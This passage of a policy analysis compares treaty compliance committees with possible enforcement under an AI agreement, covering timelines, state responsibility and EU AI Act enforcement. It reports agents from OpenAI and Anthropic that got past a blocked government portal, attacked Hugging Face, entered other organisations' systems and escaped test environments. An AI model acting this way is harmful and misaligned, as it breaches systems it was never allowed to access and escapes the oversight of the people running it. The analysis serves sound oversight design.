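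Even an urgent complaint would move slowly under the Montreal rules. If one government complained about another on 1 August, the reply could take three and a half months and arrive in mid-November, after the parties' annual meeting. The committee would probably consider the complaint the following July, and the parties would decide in November, 15 months after it was made. A government that complained in early April could get a decision in about seven months.

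Parts of this timetable would be easy to change. Under the rules published by the Ozone Secretariat, the committee meets twice a year "unless it decides otherwise", so it could meet more often without an amendment. The committee has also considered information after its reporting deadline, which is six weeks before the parties meet. In 2025 it considered a letter from Israel written less than five weeks before the parties' meeting.

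Tight finances, however, are creating pressure for less frequent meetings. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that, on current trends, the secretariat's cash balance will fall below the required reserve by 2031, and the parties are reviewing how often their bodies should meet.

The Paris committee opened its cases quickly, so its rules caused little of the delay. But its meetings can be far apart. According to the dates in UNFCCC's *PAICC Reports*, 173 days passed between its October 2025 and March 2026 meetings. Its members then twice postponed the decision on naming countries.

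Few officials had treated the February deadline as firm. Around the time it passed, the head of the UN climate secretariat was asking for plans by September. A senior official from Brazil, which would host that year's climate conference, said it didn't matter if countries took their time as long as their targets were ambitious, according to Hindustan Times' *Cause and effect*.

In Greece's case, the committee acted quickly once it received the file, but it first had to wait for the expert review. Reviewers were supposed to finish each country's initial review within a year. They took almost 13 months for Canada and almost 14 for the European Community, and the committee warned of a shortage of experts, according to the UNFCCC. Setting short deadlines for an AI agreement's committee would achieve little if there were no deadlines for the inspectors who supply its evidence.

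### How far AI moves in that time

METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is METR's estimate of how long skilled people need, and most of the tasks are in software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. Over roughly the same nine months, the Paris committee opened cases, waited for replies and held its first four consultations.

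METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. In May 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter measure, the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. The table shows how many doublings would fit into the committees' timetables at each rate.

| Period | Length in days | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4.2 months | Doubling every 196 days |
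|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, from question to suspension | 108 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Half a year, the average gap between Montreal committee meetings | 182 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| One yearly Montreal cycle | 365 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Paris, from deadline to decision on naming | 571 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 2.9 |

In one yearly cycle, the length of tasks that models can handle would grow about 17-fold at the fastest rate and nearly fourfold at the slowest.

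These figures call for some caution. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 percent. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that range by the spring. The trend can't continue indefinitely either. At the fastest rate, North Korea's 70 months would contain 24 doublings, a factor of almost 17 million, which is not a realistic forecast. The danger a model poses also doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the length of the tasks it can work on.

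An AI case could become much more serious while it was open. A refrigerant does the same damage in the sixth year of a dispute as in the first. But if a committee gave a government a year to correct a small breach of a computing limit, the government might have a far more capable model by the end of it, because better methods get more out of the same amount of computation.

The length of a training run sets a more definite deadline. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training the company's largest model at the time took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, on up to 16,000 H100 chips. At 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, that would take about 70 days. The Montreal committee's meetings of autumn 2025 and July 2026 were more than eight months apart, long enough for three consecutive runs of that length. Even the 108 days of Greece's case would have been too long to stop one.

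Using more chips shortens a training run but makes it harder to hide. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about 290 days on 10,000 H100 chips and 29 days on 100,000. The larger site would draw roughly 140 megawatts, which outsiders are much more likely to notice. A government that wants to hide a run may therefore have to train slowly, which gives inspectors more time to find it.

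### When the harm can't be undone

More frequent committee meetings help while a breach is in progress, but not if most of the harm comes from a single irreversible act. For example, even a committee that met every week couldn't recall a model that somebody had already copied.

With ozone depletion, by contrast, the harm grows roughly in step with the delay, because excess gas adds to a stock already in the air. If a country emits 100 tonnes too much each year, a committee that takes six years to stop it allows 600 excess tonnes, and one that takes a year allows 100. A late response still prevents further damage, and once the emissions stop, the stock slowly shrinks. CFC-11 has an average lifetime of about 50 years, so about 37 percent of a tonne remains after 50 years and 14 percent after a century.

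An AI model's weights, the numbers set during training, are an ordinary computer file. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 27 minutes. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its first LLaMA model with selected researchers, somebody posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people kept downloading and modifying copies.

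Capabilities can also spread without a leak. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and kept most of its methods secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities, for anyone to download. Deleting o1 at that point would not have made those abilities unavailable. Similarly, by the time a committee persuaded a government to destroy a forbidden model, others might have learned how to build one.

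The danger from a copied model may fade, since the model needs chips to run and newer models will overtake it. Other countries can also improve their defences in the meantime. But helping or penalising the state that lost control of the model would do little about copies in other people's hands. Those measures would have to come earlier, for example while the state was failing to secure the model's weights.

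States have accepted a slow procedure for irreversible harm, most clearly in the case of climate change. Some of the carbon dioxide emitted today will stay in the air for more than a thousand years, and further warming makes irreversible damage such as the death of coral reefs more likely, yet governments gave the Paris committee no power to hurry anyone. Their choice does not show that a slow procedure is adequate, since the world was on course for 2.6°C of warming in October 2026, according to The Straits Times. A single AI breach could also do serious damage by itself, whereas one late climate plan adds very little to total warming.

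### What can wait

Many AI duties wouldn't need a committee that acts fast. In November 2025 the parties to the Montreal Protocol found four countries in non-compliance for not reporting their 2024 data. By July 2026 three of them had reported, and all three were within their limits, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Another country had gone almost five years without confirming that it had a working licensing system. In 2008 Luxembourg was nearly three years late with a climate report under the Kyoto Protocol.

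Delays like these can hide a problem, but they rarely call for action within days. An AI committee could wait until its next regular meeting to deal with a late annual summary or a regulator that was slow to hire staff.

Incident reports need quick follow-up because other countries may need the warning. California's law gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A committee that meets twice a year couldn't act in time if a report missed such a deadline, so an agreement would need permanent staff who could call a government the same day.

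### Faster tools that already exist

Kyoto's shorter deadlines for cases about access to emissions trading also applied to requests to restore that access. Greece received an answer 17 days after making such a request. This speed was possible partly because people could act between meetings. The committee's chairs and vice-chairs had assigned Greece's original case to a branch eight days after it arrived, and members voted electronically on some procedural steps.

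The enforcement branch took 12 weeks to assess Greece's first plan, so it proposed a four-week target for future plans. In expedited cases, it also proposed holding the hearing and adopting its preliminary finding at the same meeting.

For AI, the most useful feature of this procedure is that delay hurts the suspended country, which gives it a reason to answer quickly and fully. An AI agreement could copy this by requiring a suspicious training run to stop until the committee cleared it. Inspectors would need a way to confirm that the machines had stopped or switched to permitted work. The accused state would also need a hearing within days, or a rival could use a false accusation to hold up its research.

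Through provisional measures, international courts can order a state to do or refrain from something while a case is pending. To obtain them from the International Court of Justice, a state must show that the Court appears to have jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are plausible, and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. The theft or release of a dangerous model would fit the last condition well.

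The International Court of Justice can act quickly. In 1999 Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. The Court ordered a stay within a day, but Arizona executed him anyway. The Court ruled in 2001 that such orders are binding. In 2022 it took less than three weeks to order Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, and Russia ignored the order.

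A court can also act before the science is settled. In August 1999, four weeks after receiving the request, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Australia, Japan and New Zealand to keep their southern bluefin tuna catches to previously agreed levels, although the scientific evidence was uncertain. A year later, however, an arbitral tribunal found that it lacked jurisdiction over the dispute and revoked the order. An AI agreement that relied on provisional measures like these would therefore need every party to accept a court's jurisdiction in advance. It would also need technical experts whom the judges could consult at once, and other parties willing to act if a state ignored an order.

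The Montreal Protocol has a weaker equivalent. While a formal dispute is pending, the Meeting of the Parties may issue "an interim call and/or recommendations". But the parties normally meet only once a year, and a government needs the support of a third of them to get an extraordinary meeting. An interim power helps little in an emergency unless a small body can use it between meetings.

Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) are more intrusive. Any party can request an inspection of any site in another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can block an abusive request within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It must let them inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival, though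 it can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate what they see.

Four and a half days may be soon enough to find chemical residues in soil or on pipes, but an operator could erase training records or send a model elsewhere in that time. The convention requires the accused state to start monitoring vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, which wouldn't stop someone sending a file over a network. An AI computing site would need to have tamper-resistant logs running before anyone suspected a violation, and inspectors would need a way to check them without learning a company's secrets.

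A government would still have to make the request. No party asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser, and a request can expose the accuser's intelligence sources. Finding a violation doesn't guarantee a quick response either. Investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons in March 2017, but the parties didn't suspend Syria's voting rights until April 2021. An AI agreement might get more use out of short-notice inspections if inspectors visited some large computing sites chosen by lot each year, because no government would have to accuse another.

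## Who answers when a private AI company causes the breach?

Only governments come before an environmental treaty's compliance committee, although private firms make most of the regulated chemicals and cause much of the pollution. Companies also train most of the leading AI models, so a government facing a committee under an AI agreement could argue that a company, not the government, broke the rules. International law gives that argument limited weight.

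### When a company's act counts as the state's

A state is responsible for what its officials do, but generally not for what private people and companies do. The International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility list the exceptions, three of which could apply to AI companies.

Article 5 applies when the law gives a company some governmental authority, as when a private firm runs a prison. If a law empowered an AI company to decide who may enter the country, those decisions would count as the state's conduct, but the company's training of a model for sale would not.

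Article 8 covers companies that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Courts have read this narrowly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped rebels in Nicaragua, but held that this support didn't make the rebels' abuses acts of the United States. The United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. A government that funds an AI laboratory or buys its models therefore isn't automatically responsible for what the laboratory does, and even owning the company isn't enough by itself.

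Under Article 11, a state is responsible for private conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own, but praising the conduct is not enough. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, and the Court treated it as an act of Iran from then on.

### The duty to take reasonable steps

Even if none of these exceptions applies, the state may have breached its own duty of due diligence, which requires it to take reasonable steps to stop private actors under its control from causing a prohibited harm. A state that breaches this duty is responsible for failing to regulate or supervise the company, not for the company's act.

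The Court described this duty in its 2010 *Pulp Mills* judgment, after Argentina complained about a mill that a Finnish company built on the Uruguayan side of a shared river. It said a state must adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly, which includes monitoring private operators. The Court found that Uruguay had breached a treaty by authorising the works without first informing the joint river commission, but it didn't find enough evidence that Uruguay had failed to control pollution. Argentina could prove the failure to notify from dates and documents, whereas the pollution claim depended on disputed science.

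In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on deep-sea mining, where every company needs a sponsoring state. The state must do its utmost to make the company comply, but doesn't have to guarantee that it will. Riskier activities require more care, and the standard can rise as knowledge improves. A contract with the company isn't enough, so the state also has to pass laws and enforce them. If it does all this and the company still causes damage, the state owes nothing, and the chamber acknowledged that victims might go uncompensated.

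The International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to climate change in 2025. A state may be responsible if it fails to regulate the emissions of private actors under its jurisdiction, and the Court expects more of states with greater means.

It is unclear how far the duty of due diligence applies to computing. The duty in *Pulp Mills* concerned significant environmental damage, and in 2021 the United States told a UN group on cyber security that it saw too little evidence of a general legal duty of due diligence. An AI agreement would be safer if it stated the duty explicitly.

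### How the Montreal Protocol reaches firms

The Montreal Protocol largely avoids the question of attribution because its limits apply to national totals. When private importers brought in refrigerants that put Saint Vincent and the Grenadines over its limit, the country had to explain the excess, and the committee didn't have to decide whether the importers' purchases were acts of the state.

Governments pass the treaty limit on to firms through quotas, licences and customs checks. Suppose a country may consume 100 tonnes of a refrigerant in a year. It gives one importer a quota of 60 tonnes and another 35, and holds 5 in reserve. If the second importer has already brought in 30 tonnes and a container with 10 more arrives, customs officers can turn it away because only 5 tonnes of the quota remain. The treaty committee sees only the annual total and never deals with either company.

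Each government also chooses its own punishments. In the United States, companies need federal allowances to produce or import HFCs. In March 2024, prosecutors in San Diego charged a man with smuggling the gases from Mexico, the first such prosecution under the American law that phases down HFCs. Licensing works less well against firms that never apply, such as China's CFC-11 producers.

Drafters of an AI agreement could copy the national total, but would need to word it carefully. The 2011 seabed opinion treated a state's responsibility "to ensure" that companies comply as a duty to make an effort. If the agreement required each party to ensure that its companies stay below a computing limit, a government could argue that it had tried its best. A government would have less room for that defence if it had promised that no training run above the limit would take place on its territory.

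### What AI laws can do

A treaty duty binds a company only if a government has the legal power to impose it. The European Union has the broadest powers so far. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, ask its provider to restrict or recall it, and fine a provider that refuses. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is less clear how far these powers cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, because the AI Act mainly regulates models placed on the market.

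Individual U.S. states have acted separately. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California has its own law, and Illinois has SB 315. State officials may therefore hold information that the federal government needs to answer a treaty committee. The United States couldn't use this as an excuse for failing to answer, because state officials count as part of the country under international law. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for the execution of Walter LaGrand even though Arizona carried it out.

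The European, Californian and New York laws mostly require companies to disclose, assess and report. They don't require permission to train a model, which would be the equivalent of an import licence. American export controls on advanced chips come closer, since an official can refuse a shipment, but a chip licence doesn't limit what the buyer later trains. A government could apply a national computing limit to companies by licensing large training runs. It would also forbid data centres to supply the necessary chips to unlicensed customers, which would give data centres part of the role that customs officers have for refrigerants.

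### The Medicare incident

An incident in Australia in June 2026 shows how these rules might apply. An OpenAI research team asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The model, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

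When the portal blocked its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the agent's contact with three other government sites, including the Institute's, as "entirely normal". That may be true of the information the agent obtained, which was public. But a safety regulator would also want to know about the failed attempt, because it suggests the intrusion into the Medicare portal wasn't a single odd response to one faulty website.

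The table shows where the time went, using Australian dates.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency running the portal | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| From the prime minister's office to the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

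OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency didn't look at it for almost 36 hours. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman directly. He called the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). But Australia isn't publicly known to have made any claim against the United States. The New Daily's *Albanese meets Trump after President rejects AI call* (2026) reports that Albanese spoke with President Trump at a dinner in New York shortly before announcing the breach. He declined to tell reporters whether he had raised the breach with Trump, according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI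 agent 'infiltrated' Australian government website, PM says*.

A claim would have been weak because no AI treaty covered the incident, the harm was minor, and the United States doubts that a general duty of due diligence exists. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) mentions existing disputes over Australia's rules for American technology companies, and a claim would have added to them.

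Australia decided to regulate the companies itself. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that in November the government accepted all of a rapid review's recommendations and announced a regulator with the power to impose penalties, with legislation to follow in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the review also asked officials to consider a new offence for a developer that "fails to take reasonable steps" to prevent its model from doing harm. The offence would hold companies to a standard similar to the due diligence that international law expects of states.

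According to HeadTopics, the agent broke no current law. The police opened no investigation, on the grounds that nobody had formally reported a crime, so nobody has really tested that claim.

### What would a committee have asked the United States?

Suppose the United States and Australia had belonged to an AI agreement that required governments to make companies control their agents and promptly notify any country whose systems an agent entered. Nothing in the public record suggests that OpenAI was exercising government authority or following American instructions, or that Washington adopted the intrusion as its own. The committee would therefore have examined what the United States did to prevent the intrusion and to ensure that Australia was notified.

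It would probably have begun with these questions:

- What rules applied to agents that a company runs internally with access to the internet, and who checked that the company followed them?
- When did any American authority learn about the intrusion?
- Why could OpenAI wait at least four weeks between recording the incident and reporting it?
- Did OpenAI's review find that its agents had entered systems in other countries?

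The US government could hardly have known about the intrusion in June, because OpenAI itself hadn't noticed. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then began reviewing billions of past agent runs and found the earlier intrusion. The July attack was public, so from then on American officials had good reason to ask what else OpenAI's agents had done. It isn't publicly known whether they asked, or when they learned about the Medicare portal.

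OpenAI probably had no duty to tell them. California's law was in force, but it requires companies to report a loss of control over a model only in narrow circumstances, such as when it causes death or injury. New York's law hadn't taken effect. According to The Standard, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that reporting such breaches was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it.

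The committee would therefore have had a stronger case over the late notice than over the intrusion itself, much as Argentina did in *Pulp Mills*. The United States could say that it couldn't have foreseen what an agent would do on one day in June, but it would find it harder to explain why no rule required OpenAI to pass on what it knew in August.

A facilitative committee would also have questioned Australia about its agencies' failure to detect the intrusion and about the portal, an old system that the government has since closed. Australia's answers wouldn't excuse OpenAI, but they would help prevent another intrusion.

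### A possible plan of action

The committee could then have asked the United States for a plan with dated benchmarks. The deadlines below are illustrative.

| Commitment | Deadline | How the committee could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Name a federal office that receives incident reports and forwards them to other governments | 3 months | Send a test message |
| Have developers search past agent runs and notify every affected country | 6 months | Compare the list of notices with what the recipients received |
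| Require notice within 72 hours of a confirmed intrusion | 12 months | Read the law and compare the dates of later incidents and notices |
| Require developers to screen agent runs with internet access within 7 days | 80 percent of runs in 12 months, 95 percent in 24 | Have independent evaluators examine a random sample of logs |

The 72-hour rule alone would have helped only a little. If OpenAI had confirmed the intrusion on 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the intrusion. If screening had also caught the intrusion within a week, Australia would have known by 29 June. The screening target matters more but is harder to check, because a developer could count a superficial automated scan as screening. The evaluators would have to plant test cases and see whether the developer found them.

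White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, has already apologised to parliament and described new internal measures against rogue agents. These measures could supply the technical content of a plan, but OpenAI can withdraw them at any time, and they don't bind its competitors. The committee would need the American government to turn them into rules for every large developer.

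The United States might not have agreed to write such a plan. AAP News' *'Wait and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip* reports that Trump rejected calls for countries to rein in AI together in the same week Australia announced the breach. The companies' support for mandatory reporting would have made that part of the plan easier to accept, but a committee that could only offer advice could have done nothing if the United States had refused.

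### Companies that work in several countries

An American company might train a model in a Norwegian data centre, supervised by a team in London, and the model might then cause harm in Australia. The American, Norwegian and British governments could each argue that another was better placed to prevent it. Responsibility was easy to assign in *Pulp Mills* because the mill stood in Uruguay, so Uruguay answered for it rather than Finland, the company's home.

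Under the law of the sea, if a deep-sea mining company has the nationality of one state but another state or its citizens effectively control it, both states must sponsor it. An AI agreement could similarly require a developer's home state to supervise the developer's safety practices, and the state that hosts the computers to know what large customers are running on them. Some of these duties would overlap, which would cost companies money, but leaving a gap between them would be worse.

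The seabed chamber also held that rich and poor sponsors owe the same general duties, because otherwise companies might register wherever supervision was weakest. The same could happen with data centres. A poorer country that hosts a very large one may need outside inspectors and training to supervise it, and the kind of help that the ozone committee arranges would be useful there.

An affected country can also set conditions for companies that sell in its market, as Australia plans to do. That gives it some power over OpenAI, but very little over a developer that has no customers there.

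### When the company knows more than its regulator

Customs officers can weigh a refrigerant cylinder and test its contents, but a government examining an AI incident may depend on the developer even to understand what happened. In the Australian case, the main source of evidence was OpenAI, the company that might be at fault. OpenAI told Australian officials about the weakness in the portal on 10 September, but they did not clearly understand what the agent had done until the company briefed them on 22 September, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*.

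Some of this is a shortage of skill, which money and training can reduce. Small countries could share a pool of inspectors, and the European Commission can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. But experts also need access, so a regulator should be able to make a developer preserve its logs as soon as an incident becomes known, and to read the logs itself rather than rely on the developer's summary.

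The standard of due diligence depends partly on a state's means, so a wealthy government has less excuse than a poor one for lacking experts. If the United States told a committee that it couldn't judge OpenAI's account, the committee could reasonably ask why the government hadn't hired people who could.

A regulator that understands the incident may still lack a penalty large enough to matter. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher quoted in Bot Mutiny, argued that the leading companies are so wealthy that it is almost impossible to fine them enough, and he wants the people who run them to be criminally liable. How far he is right depends on which law applies. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, New York's maximum fine for a first violation would be $1 million, or 0.005 percent of revenue, while the European maximum would be $600 million, or 3 percent.

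### When the government benefits from the breach

The hardest case is a government that gains from a violation but takes care not to order it. Suppose a company secretly trains a model above an agreed limit, and its government's intelligence service later uses the model. The government gave no instructions, so Article 8 probably doesn't apply. If it never publicly accepts the training run as its own, Article 11 may not apply either. The government could express regret, fine the company and keep using the model.

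Due diligence limits this escape, because a government that knows about a violation and lets it continue has failed in its own duty. The difficulty is proving what the government knew. The International Court of Justice dealt with this in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The Court refused to assume that Albania knew about the mines merely because they lay in its territory. But because Albania controlled access to the evidence, the Court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. It concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, since Albania had kept a close watch on the channel and lookouts on the coast would have seen anyone laying them.

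A committee could reason in the same way about a very large training run. A site that draws 140 megawatts needs a grid connection, permits and tens of thousands of chips, so a government would struggle to argue that it noticed nothing. The inference that the government noticed is weaker for a small site, or for an agent that misbehaves for an hour in one of billions of runs.

The government's conduct after the breach is discovered would be easier to judge than what it knew beforehand. The committee could give it a few days to stop the run, secure the model's weights and let inspectors confirm that no public agency is using the model. A government deceived by its own company would have little reason to refuse, but one that wanted the model might offer to fine the company instead. The committee shouldn't accept, because the company could treat the fine as the price of the model, and the government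 would collect the money and still be able to use the model.

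## What facilitative follow-up do AI agreements already have?

No AI agreement yet has a committee that could make such demands of a government. But several arrangements call for companies or governments to report on what they are doing, and the European Union can now also fine companies. The table compares six of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who reports, and to whom | Who reviews the reports | What can follow a shortfall |
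|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, not yet in force | Governments, to the assembly of parties | The assembly | Recommendations and negotiation |
| Hiroshima Process framework | Companies, to the OECD | Nobody checks their accuracy | Nothing formal |
| Seoul commitments | Companies, to the public | Outside groups, unofficially | Public criticism |
| EU AI Act | Companies, to the AI Office | The AI Office, with outside experts | Questions, evaluations, orders and fines |
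| White House accord | Companies, to an outside auditor and a committee of their own board | The same two | No legal penalty |
| US–China dialogue | Governments, to each other | Nobody | More talks |

### A treaty waiting for ratifications

The Council of Europe's convention looks most like an environmental treaty. Each party must report to the Conference of the Parties, where all parties are represented, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can identify problems, recommend how to interpret and apply the convention, and help parties settle disputes amicably. Parties in a dispute must negotiate or choose another peaceful way to settle it.

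The convention has no standing committee, no expert reviewers and no trigger for opening a case against a party that doesn't report. The assembly will decide the format of the reports and how to handle them, so it could still add some of these features. The convention leaves everyday supervision to an independent oversight body that each party must set up at home.

None of this has started. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). As of 23 October, the EU was still the only one of 21 signatories to have ratified, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, at least four more signatories must ratify, and at least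 three of those must be member states.

The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four governments had ratified it in December 2026, it would not have entered into force until 1 April 2027, and the first reports might not have been due until spring 2029.

Those reports may be hard to compare, because each party chooses how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles directly to companies, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures", so what counts as a shortfall in Norway might not count as one there.

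The convention also excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. An intelligence service that used a secretly trained model could fall outside it altogether. The United States signed in 2024 but hasn't ratified, and China hasn't signed.

### Companies reporting on themselves

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima Process. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer a long questionnaire on subjects including how they identify risks, protect their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

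Twenty organisations answered the OECD's questionnaire in the first round, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but not Meta or xAI. The OECD does not verify the answers, and nobody follows up with a company that sends none. Regulators and competitors can learn something from how a developer describes its own practices. But the questionnaire sets no limits on what developers do, so even an honest answer can't reveal a violation the way a country's ozone data can.

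The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are easier to check. Sixteen AI companies signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was supposed to explain which risks the company would consider intolerable, how it would test for them and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the intolerable level.

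By March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, or 60 percent of the signatories. Mistral, IBM, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu were among those without one. The 12 included xAI, which had published only a draft. xAI promised a final version within three months, missed that deadline too and published it in August.

Governments also had a deadline that February, for new climate plans under the Paris Agreement, and only 9 percent met it. The companies had an easier task because each was writing its own policy and didn't need cabinet approval. In both cases, a weak document counted the same as a strong one.

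It is harder to tell whether the companies did what they had promised in their frameworks. Google released an early version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a first safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British members of parliament accused it of breaking its promise of public transparency. Google said it had kept its commitments. The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing a report after a release, and no one had the authority to decide whether Google had complied.

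This is the sort of ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes thought a treaty body should clear up. The commitments created no such body, nor any secretariat to ask the eight companies why they were late. Writing to them would have taken little effort, and their answers might have shown whether they lacked expertise or had lost interest. The largest developers now have less choice about publishing, because California's law and the EU's rules require similar documents.

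### The EU's cooperative year

The EU gave developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, a year of help with complying with the AI Act before it could punish them. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026.

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies could sign it to show how they would meet the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, said it would treat signatories as acting in good faith during the first year even if they didn't keep every commitment immediately.

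Mätzler describes supervision in that period as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. As a lawyer who represents AI developers, he saw it first-hand, but from the companies' side.

Developers had to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that leading commercial developers gave only broad descriptions of their data, while Hugging Face had already published detailed templates. Lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the difference, since Hugging Face is much smaller. The large developers may have been reluctant to give copyright owners evidence for lawsuits, and more guidance on filling in the template wouldn't have changed that reluctance.

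### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, Mätzler reports. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed to the news site Euractiv that this was the Commission's first use of its new powers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

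According to Mondaq, one set of requests asked developers, including makers of some of the most advanced models, about safety, independent testing and monitoring after release. A second set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data and hadn't joined informal talks with the AI Office. Companies that stayed silent therefore received a formal letter, much as North Korea's silence counted against it under the Montreal Protocol.

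The letters were fairly mild. They were titled "Simple request for information" and contained no accusations of violations. But according to Mondaq, a request to a model developer must set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can then evaluate the model and order changes.

The Act also allows a negotiated solution. Before ordering anything, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to take measures against a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. This resembles a Montreal plan of action, except that the developer faces a possible fine from the start.

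That summer's security incidents were a harder case. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. By mid-October the Commission had decided that the companies' voluntary accounts weren't enough and asked both for details. It had not previously named any recipient of its requests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

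The Act may not apply to these incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest the Act's reach, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question. The agents escaped during tests, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that a Commission official argued the Act can still apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

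The official's point is reasonable. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. But a company facing a large fine would test the exemption in court. An AI agreement concerned with dangerous training would need to settle this in its text, since a model can do harm before anyone tries to sell it.

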